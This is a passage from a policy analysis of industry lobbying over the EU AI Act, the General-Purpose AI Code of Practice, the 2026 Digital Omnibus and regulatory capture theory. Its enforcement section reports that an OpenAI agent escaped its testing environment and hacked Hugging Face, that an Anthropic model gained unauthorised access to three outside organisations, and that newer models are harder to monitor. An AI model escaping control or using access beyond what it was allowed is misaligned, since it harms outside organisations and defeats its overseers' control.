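Microsoft's scores are less certain than Google's because they rely on Corporate Europe Observatory's account of its position papers. Microsoft gets 50 on risk assessment because it wanted the Act to focus only on the most capable models, and 0 on outside testing because it wanted to delete the references to independent experts. Its request to replace "environmental impact" with "energy efficiency" is harder to score, so the 50 there is a guess. Some of its stated aims are too vague to score. According to Deutscher Bundestag's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German lobby register, Microsoft wanted a sensible division of responsibility between the providers of foundation models and the providers and users of AI systems, which almost any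 outcome could fit.

Google's position on testing is clearer. Its October paper opposed compulsory outside testing regardless of risk, but accepted access to its systems as "a measure of last resort". This is close to what the final Act provides, so Google gets the same score, 25. Google also gets 25 on risk assessment because it proposed a code of practice for the most advanced models.

Mistral gets 0 on risk assessment because Arthur Mensch said that the law should regulate how people use models, not the models themselves. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he compared Mistral's models to a programming language and said application developers should make them safe. In a November statement quoted by Willison (2023), he said that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". Mistral gets its other 0 because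 he opposed disclosing training data.

The civil society column combines the positions of separate groups and doesn't represent an agreed platform. The 100 on risk assessment comes from Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, which argued for broad coverage and against letting original developers escape responsibility by adding a standard disclaimer against high-risk uses. The 75 on testing comes from Bas, who wanted an independent AI Office to assess large-scale risks. The 50 on open source combines Mozilla's wish to allow for open-source development with Bas's insistence that frontier models comply whatever their licence.

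An actor's average excludes missing positions, because scoring them as 0 or 50 would attribute opposition or moderation to the actor without evidence. Filling some of the gaps with the views of trade associations would be risky. The German AI Association (2023) sided with the French, German and Italian governments, and DIGITALEUROPE (2023) supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency, but neither statement shows what a particular company would have accepted on incident reporting or energy.

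### How the totals change

On energy, for example, Google wanted 0 and the final Act is at 50. Google's score is 0 − 50 = −50 when measured from no duties and 100 − 50 = +50 when measured from the Parliament's mandate. The next table gives the averages of such scores, with the no-duties result first and the mandate result second.

| Version | Microsoft | Google | Mistral | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
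| All duties count equally | 0 / +20 | −30 / +20 | −63 / +13 | +42 / −8 |
| Risk assessment counts three times | +14 / +29 | −21 / +29 | −56 / +31 | +45 / −25 |
| Training data summary counts three times | −21 / +7 | −43 / +7 | −69 / −6 | +42 / −8 |
| Microsoft and Google wanted no duties at all | −60 / +20 | −60 / +20 | −63 / +13 | +42 / −8 |
| Mistral accepted duties for the most capable models | 0 / +20 | −30 / +20 | −13 / +13 | +42 / −8 |
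| Mistral opposed every duty on models | 0 / +20 | −30 / +20 | −50 / +17 | +42 / −8 |
| Open-source duties left out | 0 / +20 | −30 / +20 | −63 / +13 | +38 / −38 |

In nearly every version of the scoring, the final text was better for the companies than the Parliament's mandate. The exception is Mistral when the training data summary gets triple weight, because that duty grew after the Parliament adopted its mandate. The final text was always worse for Google and Mistral than having no duties. Microsoft's result on that comparison depends on the weights and on whether it was sincere about the duties it said it could accept.

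That last question matters because companies make tactical offers. Google's paper discussed an extra tier only "if" one was required, which suggests that Google would have preferred none. Counting such offers as 0 lowers Microsoft's score against no duties from 0 to −60 but leaves its score against the mandate at +20. If a company wants a duty no stricter than either the mandate or the final Act, its score against the mandate is the difference between the two texts, whether it wanted a light duty or none.

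Mistral's stated position presents a similar problem. Mensch opposed regulating models in principle but also suggested that regulators concentrate on the most powerful ones. Using the second statement raises Mistral's score relative to having no duties from −63 to −13. The −63 score assumes Mistral opposed every duty on models, but it excludes the requirement to tell people about AI because that rule concerns how people use a model, and Mensch accepted regulation of uses.

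The civil society average also depends heavily on one duty. It includes a gain on open source, where some groups had wanted lighter rules than the Parliament did. Excluding that duty increases civil society's loss against the mandate from 8 to 38 points.

Dür and colleagues did not weight issues by importance because officials had named only the actors that played a prominent role on each issue, and the researchers expected all of those actors to care about it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a list of duties in one chapter. A company might gladly report its energy use in return for avoiding compulsory outside tests, and equal weights would not reflect the value of that trade.

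### Large American firms and European start-ups

Microsoft, Google and Mistral each score +12.5 for the Parliament's retreat on the two duties that Mistral's average covers. Microsoft and Google have a higher overall average, 20 points to Mistral's 13, only because Mistral's positions on the other duties are missing. The companies' practical gains differed much more than their scores.

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists ten duties in the final Act. An American company with a model in the upper tier must meet all ten. A French company whose model is below the threshold and meets the Act's conditions for open source has three: a copyright policy, a summary of training data and cooperation with the authorities. If the model is closed, the company has five duties, because the two documentation duties also apply. The Parliament's Article 28b would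 have applied in full to both companies.

Mistral, which began by releasing open models, therefore had more to gain from the two tiers than Google or Microsoft. When negotiators were discussing the October plan, the policy organisation The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would fall in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. The open-source exemption also conflicted with Google's argument, in its October paper, that a less capable model could be riskier if it was released in a way that let users remove the safety filters.

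The last ten days of negotiations widened the difference between the results for large and small developers. The lower computing threshold was a loss for companies training the largest models, while dropping the evaluation duty below the upper tier helped smaller developers. A single score measured from the June mandate does not show either change.

Large companies gained more on outside testing. The October plan had made tests compulsory for very capable models, which start-ups were unlikely to have. Google got almost exactly the role for outside testers that it had accepted, and Microsoft at least avoided a regular requirement. Risk assessment also focused on the most capable models, as Microsoft preferred, but that put the duty on companies like Microsoft and its partner OpenAI.

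Measured against a demand for no duties, Mistral scores lowest of the four in most versions, but it kept many of its practical freedoms. The formula ignores the cost of complying, and an actor that wants no change can never score above zero. In March 2025, Mensch described the Act as premature and too focused on technology, but also "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem, according to Bertuzzi (2025).

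### What the scores cannot show

The scores measure success but not its cause. A company that wanted none of the five duties on which Google has a position would also score +20 from the Parliament's mandate, even if it had never contacted a politician.

A duty also counts as equally strong in the scores no matter when it takes effect, but a company may value the first year without fines more than a small change in wording.

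For the duties on the largest models, the most important limitation is that the score of 50 for risk assessment reflects that the duty is binding but not how demanding it is. Google had asked negotiators to leave the methods for assessing and reducing risks to voluntary codes. The final Act made the duty compulsory but left much of its content to the Code of Practice, so companies that had argued unsuccessfully against the duty could still influence what it required.

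## Following the rules after adoption: the Code of Practice and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". It doesn't specify how many tests are enough or who should run them. Somebody had to settle these questions before companies could comply. Depending on the answers, compliance could take a few weeks' work or require a permanent department.

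Duties this broad shift lobbying to the implementing stage, where fewer institutions have a say. The Parliament had fought hardest for binding duties in 2023, but it had no vote on the Code of Practice. Only the Commission and the AI Board, in which national governments sit, had to approve it. The Code was also more technical than the Act, which made it easier to influence without attracting public attention. Companies also gained leverage they had lacked in the trilogues, because the Code was voluntary and they could refuse to sign it.

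A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies. The AI Office is likely to judge those alternatives against the Code, so the Code's wording matters even to companies that reject it.

### Who drafted the Code, and who had access

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) lists all 13, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who chaired the one on governance inside companies. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). By the end of the process, the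 Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission promised all participants high-level minutes of these workshops. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, cites sources who said the other participants never received them. The two groups based their report on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers.

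They found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the developers invited to the workshops. Some 350 other organisations, including NGOs, publishers and small businesses, had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote on which ones the AI Office should answer. They could not unmute themselves, and could react to other speakers only with emojis. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council never received a full list of participants, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

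The Commission rejected the criticism. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of workshops for model developers.

There was a practical case for those workshops, since the developers would have to apply the Code and knew which tests they could run. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did heavily outnumber the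 developers, but they did not have the same advantage in time with the chairs.

In the first draft, months before the campaign groups published their report, the chairs wrote that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". They listed a provider workshop among their sources, along with nearly 430 written submissions. The chairs therefore disclosed the developers' involvement, but other participants could not see what the developers had contributed.

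The campaign groups also raised concerns about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model developers, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties could compromise the contractors' interests but did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Wavestone declined to discuss its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not respond. The report documents the ties but no case in which a summary distorted a comment or changed the Code.

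Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, make the more serious allegation that in the last weeks of drafting, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest text. If so, those companies could object to specific sentences that nobody else had seen. Nemitz is a former Commission director who was responsible for fundamental rights, so he may have had good sources, but the article doesn't identify any. Oueslati works at The Future Society, which has campaigned for strict enforcement of the rules.

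### What changed between the first draft and the final Code

The Code went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The table compares the first draft with the July 2025 text.

| Subject | First draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of six systemic risks that every signatory must address | Not among the four named risks, but an example to consider when looking for others |
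| Outside assessment before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Outside evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| Datasets obtained from other companies | "Reasonable" copyright checks before signing a contract | No specific commitment |
| Pirate websites | "Reasonable measures" to keep crawlers away | Crawlers must avoid sites that authorities recognise as persistent infringers |
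| Performance indicators | Planned for many commitments | None |

#### Fundamental rights

The first draft named six systemic risks: offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft introduced a category of additional risks that developers only had to consider. Google and Microsoft then asked national governments to support moving discrimination into that category, and the third draft made that change.

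The sequence of request and result is clearer here than in most of the evidence from 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also found that the two companies had made the request in identical words, and concluded that they had coordinated their positions. This is plausible, although the companies may have used text from a shared trade association, and some of the matching words could be quotes from the same draft. Even if the companies did coordinate, that doesn't show that the chairs made the change because of them.

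The chairs had a legal reason for making some risks optional. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the third draft applied the same test to its optional risks. A small, cheap model can also discriminate against job applicants, so a lawyer could argue that discrimination is not specific to advanced models. But the definition also names harm to fundamental rights, which the negotiators added after the Spanish draft of November 2023. Treating such harm as an optional risk was hard to reconcile with that decision, and eight current and former members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern".

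The final Code names only four risks that every signatory must address: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they are the first to judge whether a risk is serious enough to count. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 had objected to a similar provision in the third draft, which required developers to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it. She said this left the decision to the companies.

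Like discrimination, the automation of AI research is no longer on the mandatory list of risks. The final Code instead treats it as a capability that can contribute to other risks. This treatment looks less suitable now than it did in 2025. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office included the automation of AI research in a November 2026 briefing on technological developments to the Act's Advisory Forum.

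#### Outside assessment

The Code went further than the Act on outside assessment. Negotiators had dropped regular outside tests from the Act, but the Code's first draft asked for enough independent expert testing before a model's release, by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators.

The July 2025 text keeps a version of this. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies. The first applies if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model with regard to that risk. The second applies if the developer tried early to find qualified evaluators and failed. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

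Developers that signed the Code therefore lost part of what they had gained in the trilogues. The second exception matches Google's argument in October 2023 that there were too few qualified testers. But the chairs had already raised the "current immaturity of the industry" in their first draft, so they may have drafted the exception without prompting. The requirement's value will depend on how often developers use the exceptions and whether the AI Office challenges them.

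#### Copyright

Copyright caused the most resistance. A non-profit representative told the campaign groups that industry's opposition to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" its opposition on copyright. The employers' federation BusinessEurope told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter because it affected how companies collect data for their models. Google and Microsoft argued that the proposed checks would reverse the burden of proof in copyright law.

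Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe a shift from obligations in the early drafts to encouragement in the third. For example, they say "copyright due diligence" on datasets from other companies became "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". However, the first draft asked only for "reasonable" due diligence and only "encouraged" developers to request information from their suppliers, so the change was smaller than the report suggests.

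The bigger change came between the third draft and the final Code, after the report appeared. Under the first draft, a developer buying a dataset that contained thousands of pirated novels would have had to make some checks before signing the contract. The final Code's commitments on lawful access cover material that the developer's own crawlers collect from the web, or that others collect on its behalf, but not datasets it buys. Copyright law still applies to the novels, so their authors can sue if they discover the use, but authors' groups complain that writers often have no way to do so.

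By contrast, the commitment on pirate websites became stricter, at least in its wording. The first draft committed developers to reasonable measures to exclude such sites, while the final text commits them to excluding sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers.

#### Performance indicators

The chairs originally planned to attach indicators to many of the commitments so that developers and the AI Office could tell whether the commitments had been met. As an example, their first draft described a rule requiring developers to apply certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous capability, with specific indicators for checking those safeguards. The chairs dropped the indicators in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told participants not to expect them in the final version. They wrote that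 they had "sharpened" the commitments on reporting instead.

Their decision is defensible, because indicators for a young science can quickly become outdated or reward companies for passing the wrong test. But the decision also means the AI Office has to argue about what counts as adequate in each case. A large developer is usually better placed to win that argument, because it has more data about its own model than anyone else.

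### Who signed

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. IAPP reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, encouraged companies to sign by saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs". She was trying to persuade companies to join a voluntary scheme, and "stakeholders" also included the NGOs and authors who had taken part, so the statement is weaker evidence of industry influence than critics could take it to be.

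Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that the first signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories. It still included most of the leading American and European developers, such as Anthropic, but not Meta or the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

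According to Newswav, Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would limit innovation, and it accused Europe of "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google signed despite concerns that the EU's rules could hold back innovation. Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) that Elon Musk's xAI accepted only that chapter. xAI must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

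Aleph Alpha's plan to leave out the safety chapter is a different case. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that chapter is optional for companies that neither develop a model with systemic risk nor intend to, so such a company isn't rejecting a duty by leaving it out. The AI Office also accepted that signatories might need time to implement all the measures, such as those on cybersecurity.

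#### Signatures as leverage

Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many large American companies signed it. This let companies press for weaker commitments by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the drafters wanted to give developers "enough to get them to sign". Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on whether it would sign.

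The threat not to sign the Code was probably effective, but the Commission had made it more effective than it needed to be. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission can give the Code general validity by formally adopting it, even if the companies have not signed. Developers would then have had less to gain from refusing. Nemitz and Oueslati also argue that companies often call new rules unworkable and then comply. Google, for example, once said it could not handle requests to remove personal information from search results, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

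Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, months before the text was finished, and the later concessions did not change its decision. If the drafters softened the Code to win Meta's signature, they failed. The stricter version might have lost other companies' signatures too, but nobody can test that.

The American government added to the pressure. Its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the Code, which the Commission confirmed receiving. Bloomberg, as cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that the government had also pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. Concessions in the final text may therefore reflect fear of a trade dispute as well as the companies' arguments. These causes are hard to separate because the government and the companies were asking for similar things.

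Signing also gave companies a continuing role. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code. NGOs can advise through the Advisory Forum, which elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests in November 2026. But the Forum advises on the whole Act, while the taskforce deals with what the Code's commitments require.

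### The Digital Omnibus on AI

As the Code neared completion in July 2025, Mistral, Airbus, ASML and other European companies also tried to delay the Act itself. They requested a two-year pause on both the duties of model developers and the rules for high-risk uses. The Commission publicly refused, and the duties for model developers began on 2 August as planned. In November, however, it proposed postponing the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

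Lobbying is only one possible reason for this change of course. The technical standards companies were supposed to use for high-risk systems were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites a briefing from the Parliament's researchers on this point. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point.

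Companies that wanted lighter rules needed a deal on the Omnibus. If it failed, the Act would apply as written, and the main high-risk rules would start on 2 August 2026. Opponents of lighter rules could therefore threaten to let time run out. In 2023, by contrast, a failure to reach a deal would have spared companies any new duties.

A trilogue in late April 2026 ended without agreement, mainly because the negotiators disagreed about AI built into products such as machinery, which separate safety laws already cover. They reached a deal in May, and the Parliament approved it in June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

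#### What it changed for high-risk uses

Most of the changes concern specific uses of AI. The table shows the original and new dates alongside those for model developers. The dates for the amended rules come from 高.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
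| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that creates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The ban, which was not in the European Commission's proposal, made the Act stricter. The Commission lists it as the ninth prohibited practice and gives "nudification" apps as an example. In the first draft of the Code, the chairs had asked how developers of advanced models should treat the same kinds of material. Civil society groups later protested that the third draft left measures against child abuse material voluntary. The groups eventually got a binding rule, but it applies to AI systems, not to the models behind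 them.

The formula for lobbying success shows how unevenly the companies' request for a pause fared. They asked for 24 months. The delay for stand-alone high-risk systems was 16 months, so they ended up 8 months from their goal instead of 24:

|24 − 0| − |24 − 16| = 24 − 8 = +16

The duties of model developers did not move, so their score is 24 − 24 = 0. The Omnibus helped companies that sell hiring software a good deal, but it did little for those that only train large models and sell access to them.

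#### What it changed for general-purpose models

The Omnibus left the duties of model developers essentially as they were in 2024. Its main change in this area was to give the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the original Act, the AI Office already had powers over these systems, but national authorities also had a role.

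OpenAI, for example, develops both the ChatGPT service and the models behind it, so the AI Office supervises both. If a German software company uses an OpenAI model in a hiring tool, a German authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. As an exception, national authorities keep control in some sensitive areas.

It is hard to say who gained from this. Large developers benefit from dealing with one regulator instead of as many as 27. But the AI Office knows more about their models than a national authority would, and a company can no longer hope for a lenient authority in the country it chooses as its base. Member states' slow progress also gave legislators a practical reason for the change, regardless of what the companies wanted.

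### Which demands succeeded

Companies got much of what they asked for on fundamental rights, copyright and the timetable for high-risk uses, but had less success in avoiding outside assessment or postponing the duties of model developers.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must address | Google and Microsoft | Met |
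| Weaken copyright checks on datasets from other companies | Google and Microsoft | Met in full by the final Code |
| Avoid compulsory outside testing of the largest models | Google, in 2023 | Failed for signatories, with exceptions |
| Change the Code enough for Meta to sign | Meta | Failed |
| Delay high-risk rules by two years | Mistral, Airbus, ASML and others | Two-thirds met for stand-alone systems |
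| Delay duties for model developers by two years | Mistral, Airbus, ASML and others | Failed |

The evidence of industry influence is strongest for the discrimination result, because the request, the wording and the change to the next draft are all on record. The evidence on datasets is similar but stops at the third draft. The final deletion happened when, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, only a few companies could see the text. Industry's role in the high-risk delay is the hardest to isolate, since missing standards and unprepared authorities might have forced a delay anyway.

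The measures that survived best concern dangers such as weapons and loss of control, which several of the largest developers already said they took seriously. Companies may have resisted these measures less because they cost less or matched what they were already doing. If so, the strength of the safety chapter may reflect the drafters' reliance on existing company practice as well as a defeat for industry. The first draft listed a review of "existing best practices" among its sources.

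### Where enforcement stands in December 2026

The Commission began to use its powers over model developers within weeks of receiving them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered security, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as "very cooperative" and says that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

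Two incidents in the summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the first incident from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so he may have been objecting to how late the notice came.

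The Commission's response was unusually direct. In September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

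Its actions have been more cautious. OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

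By early December, no publicly known measure against a model developer had gone beyond requests for information. In an open letter, The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and said the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

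The AI Office has limited staff for such checks. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. These complaints could alert it to problems that a developer has not reported.

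The Act may also apply less clearly to the summer's incidents than the Commission's statements imply. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute its reach because it exempts research and testing, and both incidents arose while companies were testing their models. But the Act also requires developers of the largest models to assess risks from development as well as from release and use, a point negotiators added in the last days of 2023. Microsoft had asked them in October 2023 to exempt models that were not yet on the market. If the lawyers' narrow reading prevails, developers will gain some of what Microsoft requested without a change to the law's text.

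## Deciding whether this was regulatory capture

During the AI Act negotiations, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned that rules for models would lead to "US regulatory capture" because they would favour large American companies. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for the weakening of AI rules under pressure from those companies. Since the term is used to object to both strict rules and weak ones, an accusation of capture means little without a definition and a test that some cases would fail.

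### What researchers mean by capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and serves mainly that industry. Companies lack the government's power to coerce, so they try to get the government to use it for their benefit. Stigler listed four things they seek: subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Limits on new competitors are often worth more to them than subsidies, because new companies entering the industry would take a share of any subsidy.

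One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, the limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had more trucks, where rail journeys were longer and trucks less of a threat, and where the roads were better. However, a government that only wanted to protect its roads would also set looser limits where the roads were better.

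Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". A retrospective in the economics publication ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Stigler also advised researchers to deduce a law's real purpose from its effects. That can mislead, because, as the economist Roger Noll objected, every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Mistral gained from the AI Act's two tiers, but so did university laboratories and every other small developer.

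#### Information and culture

Where a regulator gets its information may also lead it to favour an industry. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2011) argued that American administrative law gives participants an incentive to overwhelm agencies. An agency must consider every submission, so a company with enough staff can submit more detail than the agency can handle. Meta's 134-page table of amendments looks like an attempt at this, but the trilogue negotiators were free to ignore it.

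Dependence on companies' information fits the European case better than overload. An honest agency may rely on facts from the companies it regulates and lack the means to check them. The AI Office is exposed to this problem because its evaluation unit is small and developers know far more about their own models. But dependence can favour industry even when no one has captured the regulator. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe Nolan McCarty's argument that rules on complex subjects may tilt towards industry even when regulators pursue the public interest. Such rules may still leave the public better off than a ban or no rules would.

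Cultural capture works through regulators' beliefs. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American regulators had sincerely come to think that deregulating banks was good for the public. Companies may persuade a regulator with argument and evidence, which is unobjectionable, but they may also benefit from influences unrelated to the merits. Regulators are more likely to agree with people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially.

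President Macron's dinner for AI founders and Cédric O's move from a ministry to a start-up are the kind of contact Kwak had in mind, but they are weak evidence of an effect, because French officials who had never met a founder might also have wanted a national champion. Kwak himself said in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology", and he conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them.

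### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers find capture almost everywhere and seldom prove it. They define it as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

1. state what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
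2. show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry meant to produce this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The third condition requires industry to be a cause, but not the only or main one. Showing that industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator. Olney predicted that the regulator would come to take the "railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but it proves only that one interested observer expected capture.

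Historians made a similar mistake about American radio. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasters, which protected existing stations from competition. Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found no sign that those stations had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, so the stations had little need to.

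#### Weak and strong capture

Capture can damage a rule without making it worthless. Moss and Carpenter write B for a rule's benefits, K for its costs and C for the loss that capture causes. The symbol η is the smallest net benefit that makes the rule worth having. Capture is strong when:

B − K − C < η

Suppose a rule for AI models would bring benefits of 100 at a cost of 40, and any net benefit is enough to justify it. If capture destroys 20 of the benefits, the public still gains 40, so the capture is weak. If it destroys 70, the rule causes a net harm of 10, and the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it. "Weak" therefore describes the damage to the public, so even if an industry dictated every line of a rule, the capture would be weak as long as the public gained on balance.

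#### Capture that weakens rules

Stigler was mainly interested in companies that wanted more regulation to keep out rivals. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies make rules less strict than the law or the public interest requires. They think this kind is probably more common now. The judge and scholar Richard Posner would rather drop the word "capture", since companies that weaken a rule aren't seizing it for their own use. His point about the word is reasonable, but accusations against AI developers usually concern weakened rules, so the broader definition is more useful here.

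Carpenter and Moss also think that deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to count as capture than the same change made inside an agency, because voters can repeatedly endorse or reject what lawmakers do. This makes the December 2023 deal harder to call capture than the Code of Practice. The distinction is somewhat weaker in a trilogue, though, because voters can't punish whoever removed a duty if no public document names that person.

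### Persuasion, compromise and industrial policy

Officials sometimes adopt a company's position because the company is right. One way to tell is to ask whether they would have accepted the same argument from someone with nothing to gain. The argument that qualified outside testers are scarce passes this test fairly well, since the Code's independent chairs raised the immaturity of the field in their first draft. The case for lighter duties on open-source models passes too, because Open Future and other civil society groups also made it. Google's warning that outside testers might leak secrets fares worse on this test, since a confidentiality rule would largely address the risk.

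Ordinary compromise between the Parliament and the Council can also move a text towards what industry wants, without lobbying. A compromise can hide capture only if companies changed one of the opening positions, or a negotiator's view during the talks.

Industrial policy is the hardest explanation to separate from capture. France and Germany wanted AI companies of their own before the autumn of 2023, and elected governments are entitled to count jobs and technological independence as public goods. The AI Act aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Christopher Carrigan's study of the American offshore oil regulator, which many people considered a textbook case of capture, found a similar mixture. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, voters and legislators had helped push the agency towards industry by giving it aims that could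 conflict.

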